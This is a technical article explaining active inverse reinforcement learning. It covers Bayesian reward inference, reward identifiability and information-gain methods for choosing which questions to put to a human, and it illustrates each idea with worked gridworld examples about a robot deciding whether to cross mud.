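# Active inverse reinforcement learning: asking people where reward ambiguity matters most

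## Inferring a reward from behavior, and choosing what to ask

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers what a person wants from what the person does. It produces a reward function, which assigns each state or action a number for how much the person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer writes the reward function, and a program searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. For many tasks, though, nobody can write the reward function well. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of training a robot to clean a table or scramble an egg. A simple formula over the robot's sensor readings will often produce behavior that scores well but leaves the person dissatisfied.

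Stuart Russell posed the problem of inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave early methods for solving it. Engineers have since applied IRL to robots, route-finding in Google Maps and cars in heavy traffic, according to a survey of uses in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026).

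Behavior usually fits many reward functions. In an example from *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown, Cui and Niekum, 2019), someone who sets a vase in the middle of a table may want it centered, or may accept any spot on the table. In active IRL, the learner (the program that infers the reward) therefore chooses its own questions. It may ask for a demonstration from a particular starting point, or for the person's preference between two recorded attempts.

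### A small gridworld

Researchers often work out these ideas on a gridworld, a board of squares on which a simulated robot moves one square at a time. Six squares are enough here:

| Start | Mud | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| Dry | Dry | Dry |

The robot's position is the state. Its actions are the moves up, down, left and right that keep it on the board. The dynamics are the rule for how actions change the state. On this board a move always succeeds, but on an icy board a move right might sometimes slide the robot down instead. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a policy is a rule that determines what the robot does in each state. States, actions, dynamics and a reward function together make up a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical setting of the field.

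Suppose that entering a dry square brings a reward of −1, a small penalty for time, and that reaching the goal brings 10 and ends the run. The discount factor γ is 0.9, so each move of delay multiplies a reward's weight by 0.9. The long way round, along the bottom row, has a discounted total of −1 − 0.9 − 0.81 + 7.29 = 4.58. The total for the short way depends on what the owner thinks of mud. If mud is harmless and brings −1 like any other square, the total is −1 + 9 = 8. If the owner hates muddy wheels and mud brings −10, the total is −10 + 9 = −1.

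Each decision depends on the optimal Q-value, Q\*(s, a), which is the discounted total reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. At the start square, moving down has a Q-value of 4.58 under either view of mud, while moving right has a Q-value of 8 or −1, depending on the view.

### Why infer a reward when one could copy the policy

A program could skip the reward and imitate the person's moves directly, which is called behavioral cloning, but the copied moves can fail when circumstances change. If a wall is added in the middle square of the bottom row, a robot that has copied "down, then right" from an owner who avoids mud will drive into it. A robot that has learned the owner's reward can plan again. Staying on the two open squares earns −1 per move forever, a discounted total of −10, so crossing the mud at −1 is better. Ramachandran and Amir (2007)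 make the general case for learning rewards in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describing them as the most succinct and transferable representation of a task.

A learned reward carries over to new dynamics when the demonstrations come from varied enough circumstances, but a reward learned in a single environment may carry over no better than copied behavior. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compared reward learning with behavioral cloning on randomly generated environments with 20 states and five actions. After 100 demonstrations, they tested each method on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics and recorded its worst shortfall from the expert's performance. Behavioral cloning had a shortfall of 15.1 on their scale, and a reward learned in a single environment did slightly worse, at 18.2. A reward learned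 from several environments, which the learner chose as it went along, had a shortfall of only 2.9. On a more uneven collection of training environments, the three figures were 20.0, 24.4 and 12.6.

### The Bayesian version

One demonstration rarely identifies a single reward function, so Ramachandran and Amir proposed that the learner assign a probability to each candidate. The initial probabilities are the prior. After each observation, the learner updates them with Bayes' theorem to get the posterior.

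The revision needs a model of how a person with a given reward would act. The usual one treats the person as Boltzmann-rational, meaning that they pick better options more often but not always:

P(a | s, r) = exp(β Q\*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(s, a′))

The sum runs over all actions a′ available in state s. The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the person picks the best action. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows they come closer to always choosing the best action. The learner multiplies the prior probability of each reward function by the probability of the observed action under that reward function, then rescales the results to sum to one.

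Suppose the learner on the six-square board starts undecided between the two views of mud, and β is 0.5. The owner moves down from the start.

| | Mud harmless (−1) | Mud bad (−10) |
|---|---|---|
| Q\* of moving right | 8 | −1 |
| Q\* of moving down | 4.58 | 4.58 |
| Probability of moving down | 0.15 | 0.94 |
| Prior | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Prior × probability | 0.077 | 0.471 |
| Posterior | 0.14 | 0.86 |

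One move has taken the learner from even odds to 86% confidence that the owner dislikes mud. How much one observation should count depends heavily on β. The same move would yield only 60% confidence if the owner were careless (β = 0.1), but 99.9% if β were 2. Most work on IRL assumes that the learner knows β in advance.

A second move down from the same square would raise the 86% to 97%. The learner can multiply the evidence from the two moves because Ramachandran and Amir assume that the person follows one fixed policy and is trying to collect reward rather than exploring.

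Real problems have infinitely many candidate rewards, too many to list in a table. Ramachandran and Amir instead sampled rewards with a random walk that visits each region of the space of reward functions in proportion to its posterior probability. On random problems of 10 to 1,000 states, their method recovered rewards and policies with substantially smaller errors than Ng and Russell's algorithm. But it was slow, because the Q-values depend on the best policy for each reward function, so changing the reward can mean solving the planning problem again. Later Bayesian methods were mostly limited to small problems for the same reason, while the large applications in maps and driving used a single best-guess reward.

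Bajgar and colleagues avoid the obstacle by putting a probability distribution over Q-values and computing rewards from them. The reward for an action is its Q-value minus the discounted value of the best next action, which takes one step to compute. Their method is the first Bayesian one to learn from raw pixels, which it did in two Atari games, and it keeps the measure of uncertainty that an active learner needs.

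### Comparisons

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not produce, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. A comparison shows the person two trajectories and asks which is better. The standard model for the answer is the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented in 1952 for ranking things from paired contests. If R(ξ) is the total reward along trajectory ξ, then

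P(ξ₁ preferred to ξ₂) = exp(β R(ξ₁)) / [exp(β R(ξ₁)) + exp(β R(ξ₂))]

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with two options. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalize the point in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* by treating a demonstration as a choice among all the trajectories the person could have produced, and a comparison as a choice between the two on the screen. On the six-square board, asking the owner to compare the muddy route with the dry one gives exactly the figures in the table above, because the routes' discounted totals equal the two Q-values at the start.

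Only the difference between the two totals affects the answer. Christiano and colleagues liken this to chess ratings, where the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often one beats the other. This also limits what we can learn from a comparison. In an example from Jeon and colleagues, a robot crosses a room with a rug, and the person prefers the path that avoids the rug. Both paths end at the goal, so the answer doesn't show how much the person cares about reaching it.

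### Regret

The learner needs a measure of how much its remaining uncertainty could cost. Regret is the true reward lost by following a policy instead of the best one:

Regret(π) = V\*(s₀) − V^π(s₀)

Here V\* is the discounted total that the best policy earns from the starting state s₀, and V^π is the same total for the policy π, both under the person's true reward. The learner does not know that reward, but it can average regret over the posterior. After the owner's one move down, the dry route has no regret if mud is bad and a regret of 8 − 4.58 = 3.42 if mud is harmless, which averages to about 0.48 over the posterior. The average for the muddy route is about 4.8.

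Ramachandran and Amir proved that the policy with the lowest expected regret is the best policy for the average reward function, so the robot can plan as if the reward for mud were −8.74, without comparing policies under every candidate reward function. A policy with low expected regret can still have a small chance of high regret. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) sets a stricter standard for settings where errors are dangerous, requiring regret to stay below a chosen tolerance with high probability. If the tolerance is 1 and the required probability is 90%, the dry route fails after one observed move because it still has a 14% chance of a regret of 3.42. It meets the standard after two observed moves down.

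### The active loop

An active learner repeats a short cycle:

1. Hold a posterior over reward functions, starting from the prior and any demonstrations already in hand.
2. Score each possible query with an acquisition function, a formula that ranks queries by how useful their answers are likely to be.
3. Put the highest-scoring query to the person.
4. Update the posterior with the answer.
5. Stop if the budget of questions has run out or the remaining risk is low enough. Otherwise return to step 2.

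On the six-square board, how much the learner finds out depends heavily on which square it asks about. Asking for a move from the square directly below the goal doesn't change the posterior, because moving up has a Q-value of 10 and moving left has a Q-value of 6.2 whether mud is harmless or bad. If the learner asks about the start square instead, a move right raises its confidence that mud is harmless from 50% to 94%, and the other answer raises its confidence that mud is bad from 50% to 86%.

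Bajgar and colleagues end the cycle after a fixed number of demonstrations. Brown and colleagues instead have the learner estimate, for every state, how much its current policy might lose there in a near-worst case. The learner asks about the state with the largest estimated loss, and stops once that loss falls below a safety threshold.

A learner has to limit its questions because human time is expensive. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, contractors took three to five seconds on an average comparison, and each task took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. A reinforcement learner may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and paying a person to rate all of it would be too expensive, so the contractors judged less than 1% of what the program did. A demonstration can be more expensive than a comparison. Villin and colleagues point out that a robotics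 laboratory can change the friction or mass of an object cheaply, while each new demonstration requires a skilled operator.

Waiting for data to accumulate unprompted has a different weakness. Ordinary behavior seldom includes the situations where mistakes are worst. For its *WOD-E2E* (2025) dataset, the self-driving company Waymo searched its driving records for rare and difficult scenarios. The automated search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1% of the total, and human reviewers then cut that to 0.03%. *"Curse of Rarity" for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) traces the safety problems of self-driving cars to this scarcity combined with the huge number of ways a traffic scene can vary, and finds similar problems in medical diagnosis and aerospace. An active learner can ask about the situations missing from its data. In a three-lane highway simulation by Brown and colleagues, the learner's questions shifted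 toward infrequent states and corner cases as it saw more ordinary driving.

### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about how to score queries in step 2. Some rank them by how much the answer should teach the learner about the reward function, others by how much it could improve what the robot does. These goals often coincide, but Bajgar and colleagues describe how they can differ. Once the learner knows that one action is worse than another, the exact size of the gap may still be useful to someone studying the person's motives, but not to a robot that will avoid the action anyway. Brown and colleagues favor ranking by performance, and criticize earlier methods for trying to reduce uncertainty without considering the policy the robot will actually follow.

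The other dispute is about how well the learned reward applies to new situations. A learner can ask only about situations it can set up or describe, and people will use the robot in others. Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the error in new environments that has two parts. One part shrinks as demonstrations accumulate. The other comes from aspects of the reward that don't come up in any of the available environments, so more questions in those environments can't reduce it. For example, if no board in the laboratory contains lava, the owner's moves there can't show how bad lava is. How much careful questioning can improve safety depends on how large the second part is in practice and whether a learner can identify the missing aspects before the robot encounters them.

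## Reward ambiguity, and when it changes what an agent does

A learner can be unsure or wrong about a reward function for three reasons. Statistical ambiguity comes from having too few answers, like the 14% chance of harmless mud that remained after one observed move. Structural ambiguity remains even after unlimited answers, because several reward functions produce the same behavior in the environment the learner observes. Misspecification means the true reward function isn't among the learner's candidates.

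Asking more questions resolves statistical ambiguity if the answers depend on the unknown part of the reward. It resolves structural ambiguity only if the learner changes the environment or the form of the question, and it doesn't fix misspecification.

### Structural ambiguity

If the learner assumes only that the person acts optimally, a reward of zero everywhere fits any behavior, because every action is then equally good. Doubling every reward doesn't change the best policy, and neither does adding a constant to every reward in a task that never ends. On the six-square board, however, the run ends at the goal, so a large enough bonus per move would make wandering better than finishing. Rewards in states that nobody can reach can take any value without changing the best policy.

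Treating the person as Boltzmann-rational removes some of this freedom. The model now predicts that the person would act at random if the reward were zero everywhere, and would choose the best action more often if the reward were doubled. But the learner must know β to determine the reward's scale, since the Boltzmann formula contains only the product of β and the Q-values.

Potential shaping is harder to remove. Ng, Harada and Russell described it in 1999. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, with zero for states that end the run, and change the reward to

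R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s′ is the state in which the move ends. The agent receives an advance on entering a state and pays it back on leaving. All the Q-values at a state s shift by the same amount, −Φ(s), so the ranking of actions there doesn't change.

If Φ is 10 on the mud and 0 elsewhere for the owner who hates mud, entering the mud now brings −10 + 9 = −1, and moving from the mud to the goal brings 10 − 10 = 0. The muddy route still totals −1, and the robot still goes round. But anyone reading the mud entry in the new reward function would think mud was as harmless as dry ground.

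Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what unlimited data of various kinds leave undetermined in a fixed environment:

| Unlimited data | Changes to the reward that the data cannot reveal |
|---|---|
| All the optimal actions in every state | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
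| A Boltzmann-rational policy, with β known | Potential shaping; moving reward between the possible outcomes of one action while keeping its average |
| Noisy comparisons of complete trajectories | Potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state; rewards of unreachable moves |
| Noisy comparisons of fragments of any length | Rewards of impossible moves |
| Error-free comparisons of fragments | Rewards of impossible moves; rescaling, and in some environments other changes that preserve order |

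Comparing single moves on the six-square board can expose the shaped reward, which comparing complete routes can't do. The owner would strongly prefer a step onto dry ground to a step into mud, whereas the shaped reward gives both steps −1. Noisy comparisons also reveal more about the reward than error-free ones, because the rate of mistakes shows how close two options are in value. This advantage depends on people making mistakes at the rates the Boltzmann formula predicts.

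Moving reward between outcomes can be dangerous when the dynamics change. Suppose the board is icy, and a move right from the start lands in the mud half the time and slides down onto dry ground the other half. For the owner who hates mud, the move has an average reward of −5.5. A reward function that gives −1 for landing in the mud and −10 for sliding down has the same average, so no behavior on the icy board can distinguish the two. Once the ice melts, a robot with the wrong function drives into the mud. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for actions whose dynamics change, such a learned reward can have any average in the new environment. Their result depends on letting the reward vary with each move's outcome. If the learner instead assumes one reward per square, the owner's ordinary moves down are evidence against a reward of −10 for that dry square.

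### Statistical ambiguity and misspecification

Many questions resolve only a little of the ambiguity about the reward. Villin and colleagues measure how much a question resolves by how much the best policy shifts when the reward changes in a given direction. The learner needs only a few demonstrations to estimate that part of the reward if the policy shifts a lot, but many if it shifts only slightly.

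A learner can become confident in a wrong reward when the true one is not among its candidates. Suppose the owner's true reward for mud is −4, but the learner considers only −1 and −10. With β at 0.5, the owner moves right from the start about 55% of the time, while the candidates predict 85% and 6%. If the owner moves right 11 times out of 20, a learner that started with even odds will end up at about 500,000 to 1 that mud is harmless (−1). Asking the same question again makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer, but comparing the predicted frequencies with the observed ones could expose the problem.

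The model of how the person behaves can also be wrong. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrations are rarely perfectly optimal or Boltzmann-rational, and they leave demonstrations that are neither to future work.

### Decision-relevant ambiguity

Much of the ambiguity may never matter. Skalse and colleagues compare the ambiguity left by the data with the ambiguity an application can tolerate. If every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the application, the learner doesn't need to choose between them.

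For an agent that will act in an environment E, the ambiguity is decision-relevant if no single policy is optimal in E under every reward function that the learner still considers possible. Its size is the expected regret of the best compromise:

D(E) = min over π of Σ P(r | answers) × Regret(π; r, E)

The sum is over reward functions r, and P is the learner's posterior. D(E) is zero exactly when one policy is optimal for every reward function with positive probability. D depends on E, so the same posterior can be harmless for one E and harmful for another.

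A simpler version of the mud problem, without discounting, shows this. Crossing the mud carries an unknown penalty m, and going round carries a penalty c, which depends on the length of the detour and which everyone can see. The owner always takes the route with the smaller penalty. At c = 2 the owner goes round, which shows only that m is greater than 2. Suppose the learner has two candidates left for m, 4 and 9.

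| Cost of going round (c) | Best choice if m = 4 | Best choice if m = 9 | Loss from wrongly believing 4 | Loss from wrongly believing 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Go round | Go round | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | Cross | Go round | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | Cross | Go round | 1 | 4 |
| 10 | Cross | Cross | 0 | 0 |

At c = 6, a robot that wrongly believes the penalty is 4 crosses and loses 9 instead of 6, while one that wrongly believes it is 9 goes round and loses 6 instead of 4. If the two penalties are equally likely, crossing has an expected regret of 1.5 and going round has an expected regret of 1, so the robot should go round and D is 1. It should cross only if the probability that the penalty is 9 is below 40%. If a robot will only ever meet detours with c below 4 or above 9, it makes no practical difference which penalty is right.

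Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024) build a learning method on the same observation in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*. They aim to identify only a class of reward functions that lead to the same behavior, not the exact reward, and they let the designer define "the same". If people answer questions about a simulator but the robot will work in the real world, they recommend comparing the reward functions on real-world trajectories.

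If the owner makes no mistakes, watching them at c = 2 would never show whether m is 4 or 9. A Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 0.5 would sometimes cross anyway, about 27% of the time if m is 4 and 3% if m is 9, so the mistakes would eventually reveal the penalty. With β = 2, the figures are 1.8% and less than one in a million, and the learner might watch 50 trips before seeing a single crossing, even if m is 4. Most proofs that a reward is identifiable rely on information from such mistakes.

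### What two environments can identify

Ng and Russell (2000) assumed that the person always takes the best action and that rewards depend only on the state. They characterized the set of reward functions that fit the person's policy, then chose the one that most sharply separates that policy from the alternatives. The chosen function is not necessarily the person's own.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, assume an entropy-regularized expert, who gains a bonus for varying their actions as well as the reward itself. The expert's choices follow a Boltzmann formula, with Q-values that include the future bonuses. For a known policy π, every reward function that fits has the form

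r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ is the weight of the bonus, T gives the probability of each next state s′, and v can be any function of the state. The terms in v are potential shaping, averaged over the possible next states. With 20 states and five actions, the reward function has 100 numbers. The policy provides only 80 independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must sum to one. That leaves 20 free, one per state.

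A Q-value combines the immediate reward with the value of what follows, which makes the reward hard to identify. Observing the same preferences under two discount factors, or under sufficiently different dynamics, can separate the two. Cao and colleagues prove that the reward is then identifiable up to a constant, assuming that the learner knows the policies and dynamics exactly and that the reward depends only on the state and action. According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments can't rule out another reward function if shaping the true reward produces it in both, with one potential in the first environment and another in the second.

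*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turned this into a test that a computer can run. For each action a, let T₁(a) and T₂(a) be the matrices of transition probabilities in the two environments, and let I be the identity matrix. Putting I − γ₁T₁(a) and I − γ₂T₂(a) side by side for each action and stacking the results gives a single matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant if and only if this matrix has rank 2|S| − 1, where |S| is the number of states. Each expert leaves |S| unknown values, and with this rank the equations fix everything except the constant.

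Two environments often meet the rank requirement. In 100 random trials with 18 states and five actions, the rank was the required 35 every time. On a 100-square gridworld, changing the share of random movement from 40% to 20% was enough to meet it.

But Rolland and colleagues also prove that no number of experts can identify the reward if the state includes something that changes by itself, such as the weather or a stock-market shock. An owner may be happier on sunny days but can't change the weather, so that preference never affects the owner's choices. For the same reason, a robot that can't change the weather loses nothing by not knowing the owner's preference.

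Their results on new environments support this. Any reward function compatible with two experts gives an optimal policy in a third environment if and only if watching an expert there would not narrow down the reward any further. On a gridworld with changing wind, four experts who had faced different wind patterns were enough to find the optimal policy under new ones, although the reward remained unidentified. In a model of a firm's investments, the test matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed for full identification, but the learner could still predict the firm's best policy under much larger shocks to productivity. When the reward was also known to be a weighted sum of three accounting quantities, the learner could recover the weights exactly.

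*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), by Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh, makes a related distinction between representational ambiguity, which they consider superficial, and experimental ambiguity, which a learner can eliminate by observing behavior in several environments.

### When the environments are too similar

Real learners have a finite number of demonstrations, so they can find only a reward function under which the experts look nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing the rank test is then not enough. Their example has two states, and the expert wants to be in state 1. In the first environment, actions have no effect on the next state. In the second, one action has a tiny effect. This pair of environments passes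 the rank test however tiny the effect is, but the opposite reward, which penalizes state 1, explains the behavior almost as well. In a third environment where actions do matter, an agent with the opposite reward falls about 4.81 short of the best possible score, on a scale where being in state 1 forever would earn a discounted total of 10.

They replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. Each environment has a set of reward changes that behavior there can't reveal, which forms a flat subspace in the space of all reward functions. The two subspaces always share the constant. If they otherwise meet at a wide angle, a reward function that lies close to the truth in both environments must be close to it overall. If the angle is narrow, it can be far away. Writing θ for the smallest angle apart from the shared constant, the loss in any new environment is at most

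ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)]

where ε̂ is the largest amount by which either expert falls short of optimal under the learned reward, and η and σ are constants of the problem. Halving a small angle roughly quadruples the bound. A reward learned from one expert also has a guarantee, but only for dynamics close to the original.

The bound gives little practical assurance. With the usual entropy bonus, its constants grow exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), which measures how far ahead the expert plans. They also grow as the expert acts less randomly, just as the owner at c = 2 reveals less by making fewer mistakes. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect similar guarantees to be difficult to obtain for an expert with no randomness, unless the learner restricts the possible rewards. The angle still predicted the direction of their experimental results. They learned rewards from two experts on a windy gridworld,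 one in a north wind and one in an east wind, using 1,000 to a million demonstrations. Stronger winds made the two environments more different, and the learned rewards then transferred better to a south wind and to a board with rearranged controls.

### Acting without another question

A learner that can't ask again can still choose cautiously. Lazzati and Metelli (2025) propose minimizing the worst loss over all the reward functions that fit the data, in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. In the mud problem at c = 6, crossing could lose 3 and going round could lose 2, so a robot that must pick one goes round. Crossing at random 40% of the time would do better, with an expected loss of 1.2 whichever penalty is true.

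They call this smallest worst-case loss the uninformativeness of the data for the task. If it exceeds what the user can accept, the user must collect more feedback or settle for a weaker guarantee. In their demonstration, the learner estimates how strongly a simulated person, Alice, prefers one driving policy to another. After six pieces of feedback, her preference could be anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02 under the reward functions that still fit. This range includes zero, so the learner can't be sure which policy she prefers. The cautious estimate is the midpoint, 0.2, and the true value was 0.39. The cautious estimate can be wrong by at most 0.82, while an arbitrary choice among the fitting functions could be wrong by 1.64.

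Guarding against the worst case can lose a lot of reward. If the learner is 95% sure that the penalty is 4, going round at c = 6 has an expected regret of 1.9, against 0.15 for crossing. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, therefore prefer to average over the reward functions that fit. The average depends on the prior. They show that making every reward between −1 and 1 equally likely seems neutral but favors some policies before there is any evidence. They construct a prior that favors no policy in the original environment, and derive a short formula for the average reward. For an expert who always acts optimally, this average is 1 for the action the expert took in each visited state and 0 for the other actions there.

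An agent that plans with this reward largely repeats the behavior it saw. When Lazzati and Metelli reversed the effect of every arrow on a 10-by-10 grid, the policy they computed still repeated the expert's actions where it could. In the mud problem, a robot of this kind would tend to go round at c = 6 because the owner went round at c = 2, even though crossing would be better if the penalty were 4. If the owner is available, the robot can resolve the choice by asking what they would do at c = 6.

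## Information gain: asking what teaches most about the reward

A robot that can ask its owner about detours still has to choose which detour to ask about. Suppose it knows only that the mud penalty m lies between 0 and 16, with every value equally likely, and that the owner always takes the route with the lower penalty. If the detour has a penalty of c = 8, the owner's choice shows whether m is above or below 8, which halves the range. If c = 14.5, the owner will probably cross the mud, which would rule out less than a tenth of the range.

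Information gain measures this difference. Dennis Lindley introduced it in 1956 to measure how useful an experiment is, and David MacKay proposed it for active learning in 1992, as Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023) recount in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*.

### Entropy and mutual information

Entropy measures uncertainty. For a quantity X that takes the value x with probability P(x), it is

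H(X) = −Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)

Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0 bits. On the six-square board, a learner with even odds on the two views of mud has 1 bit of uncertainty. The owner's one move down shifts the odds to 14% and 86%, which reduces the uncertainty to 0.58 bits.

The mutual information of X and Y is the average fall in the entropy of X from finding out Y:

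I(X; Y) = H(X) − Σ P(y) H(X | y)

Mutual information is symmetric, so learning X reduces uncertainty about Y, on average, by as much as learning Y reduces uncertainty about X. It is also never negative, so a learner's uncertainty cannot increase when averaged over all possible answers, although a single answer can increase it, for instance by contradicting a strong belief.

### Two forms of information gain

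The information gain of a query q is the mutual information between the reward function r and the person's answer y. The symmetry gives two ways to calculate it:

IG(q) = H(r) − Σ P(y | q) H(r | y, q)

IG(q) = H(y | q) − Σ P(r) H(y | r, q)

The first formula measures the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior. On the six-square board with β = 0.5, the learner assigns a 55% probability to a move down from the start, which would leave 0.584 bits of uncertainty about the reward. A move right would leave 0.343 bits. The weighted average is 0.475 bits, so the query has an information gain of 1 − 0.475 = 0.525 bits.

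The second formula starts with the predictive entropy, which is the learner's uncertainty about the person's answer. It then subtracts the uncertainty about the answer that would remain if the learner knew the reward function, averaged over the possible reward functions.

| Query on the six-square board | Predictive entropy | Average entropy given the reward | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
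| Move from the start | 0.993 | 0.468 | 0.525 |
| Move from the square below the goal | 0.558 | 0.558 | 0 |

A learner may fail to predict an answer because it doesn't know the reward, or because the person sometimes picks the worse option. The second kind of uncertainty would remain even if the learner knew the reward, so subtracting it leaves the part that an answer can reduce. For example, below the goal, the owner makes the wrong move 13% of the time, however they feel about mud. The learner can't be sure what the owner will do there, but watching won't teach it anything about the reward.

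A query has high expected information gain when each candidate reward predicts a definite answer and these predictions differ (Shin, Dragan and Brown, 2023, *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*).

The second formula is also usually easier to compute, because a comparison has only two possible answers while a reward function may have dozens of unknown numbers. For demonstrations, *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2024) estimates the information gain by drawing reward functions from the posterior and simulating the trajectories that a Boltzmann-rational person with each one would produce. It divides each trajectory's probability under the reward function that generated it by its average probability under all the sampled ones, then averages the logarithm of this ratio. Concentrating the simulations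 on promising starting states roughly halved the computation for the same result. Bajgar and colleagues have since used the score in Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing task with continuous states.

### The mud penalty in bits

An owner who always takes the higher-reward route never acts at random, so the subtracted term is zero and the information gain equals the predictive entropy. At c = 8, the owner is equally likely to cross or go round, and watching the owner gives 1 bit. At c = 14.5, the owner crosses with probability 91%, and watching gives about 0.45 bits.

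The first formula gives the same figures. A penalty that could lie anywhere in a range of width w has an entropy of log₂ w, which is 4 bits at the start. If the owner goes round at c = 14.5, the range shrinks to 1.5 and the learner gains 3.4 bits, but this happens only 9% of the time. Otherwise the learner gains just 0.14 bits. (Changing the units of the penalty changes its entropy but not the gain, because the same amount is added before and after the answer.)

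Randomness in the owner's choices reduces the information gain. At the best detour, c = 8, the learner gains 0.85 bits per observed choice from a Boltzmann-rational owner with β = 2, but only 0.45 bits from one with β = 0.5. The learner would gain about as much as the latter from watching a perfectly reliable owner at c = 14.5.

### Action entropy and policy entropy

Some active learners have used scores that include only part of information gain. In 2023, Sehee Kweon, Himchan Hwang and Frank Park proposed asking for demonstrations that pass through states where the person's actions are hard to predict. Their score, action entropy, is the predictive entropy without subtracting the entropy expected to remain if the reward were known.

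In their work on PAC apprenticeship learning, Bajgar and colleagues built a gridworld where querying the state with the highest action entropy fails completely. One corner is a "jail" that the robot can never leave. The four moves and staying put all have the same effect there, so a Boltzmann-rational person picks each of them 20% of the time, whatever the reward. The action entropy is log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits, the highest possible with five actions, so the learner keeps asking for demonstrations from the jail and learns nothing from them. Information gain subtracts the entropy that would remain if the reward were known, which is also 2.32 bits, so the information gain in the jail is 0.

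The problem also occurs, less severely, on ordinary boards. On 8-by-8 gridworlds with random rewards, choosing queries by action entropy helped little after about 50 queries, because the learner kept returning to states with several similarly good actions. Scoring states by the entropy of their Q-values had a related weakness in the earlier experiments. On the jail board, it beat random questioning at first, then fell behind as the learner kept sampling states where uncertainty would not shrink.

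Manuel Lopes, Francisco Melo and Luis Montesano, who introduced active IRL in 2009, used policy entropy, which measures uncertainty about the probabilities with which the person picks each action. This avoids the jail, since the learner already knows that every probability there is 20%. Bajgar and colleagues give a different counterexample, with two states and β = 2:

| | State A | State B |
|---|---|---|
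| Reward of the first action | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) | 5 (50%) or 7 (50%) |
| Reward of the second action | 2 (10%) or 3 (90%) | 1 |
| Does the learner know a best action? | No | Yes, the first |
| Policy entropy, as they calculate it | 0.860 bits | 1.0 bits |

The learner would ask about B, where it already knows what to do. But this calculation counts any two different policies as separate outcomes, however similar they are. In B, the person picks the first action 99.97% of the time if its reward is 5 and 99.9994% of the time if it is 7. Lopes and colleagues instead sorted action probabilities into bins and computed the entropy over the bins. With ten equal bins, both of B's probabilities fall in the top bin, so its score drops to zero. State A keeps its 0.860 bits because its possible probabilities of 12%, 50% and 88% fall in different bins. The learner would need about 3,000 bins to prefer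 B, so the example isn't a counterexample to the rule as Lopes and colleagues defined it.

The example works again with different rewards. If the first action in B has a reward of 1.5, the person picks it 73% of the time, and if the reward is 3, 98% of the time. These probabilities fall in different bins, so B again scores 1 bit, even though its first action is certainly better.

Information gain does well on the original numbers. One observed action yields 0.085 bits about the reward in A and only 0.00015 in B, since the learner would need thousands of observations to notice the difference between B's two policies. But on the repaired numbers, B yields 0.108 bits, so a learner that maximizes information about the reward also asks about B. It would learn about the size of the reward there, but this could not change its choice of action.

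### The log-determinant form for linear rewards

Many methods assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as the number of muddy squares and the number of moves. The unknown weights form a vector θ. If the posterior over θ is a normal distribution, its entropy is

H(θ) = constant − ½ log₂ det Λ

where Λ, the information matrix, is the inverse of the covariance matrix. A larger determinant means a smaller region of plausible weights. A query that adds information M has a gain of

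IG(q) = ½ log₂ det(Λ + M) − ½ log₂ det Λ

Choosing queries to maximize this determinant is called D-optimal design in statistics. For linear regression with a normal prior, this is equivalent to maximizing information gain, according to *cvxoptdes* (2026), which describes software for designing experiments. For comparisons and demonstrations, the formula is an approximation because the posterior is not exactly normal.

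*Reviving The Classics* (2025) applies D-optimal design to comparisons used in training language models. Let x be the difference between the features of the two options, and p the predicted probability that the person prefers the first. Under the Bradley-Terry model, M = β² p(1 − p) xxᵀ, and the gain simplifies to

IG(q) = ½ log₂[1 + β² p(1 − p) xᵀΛ⁻¹x]

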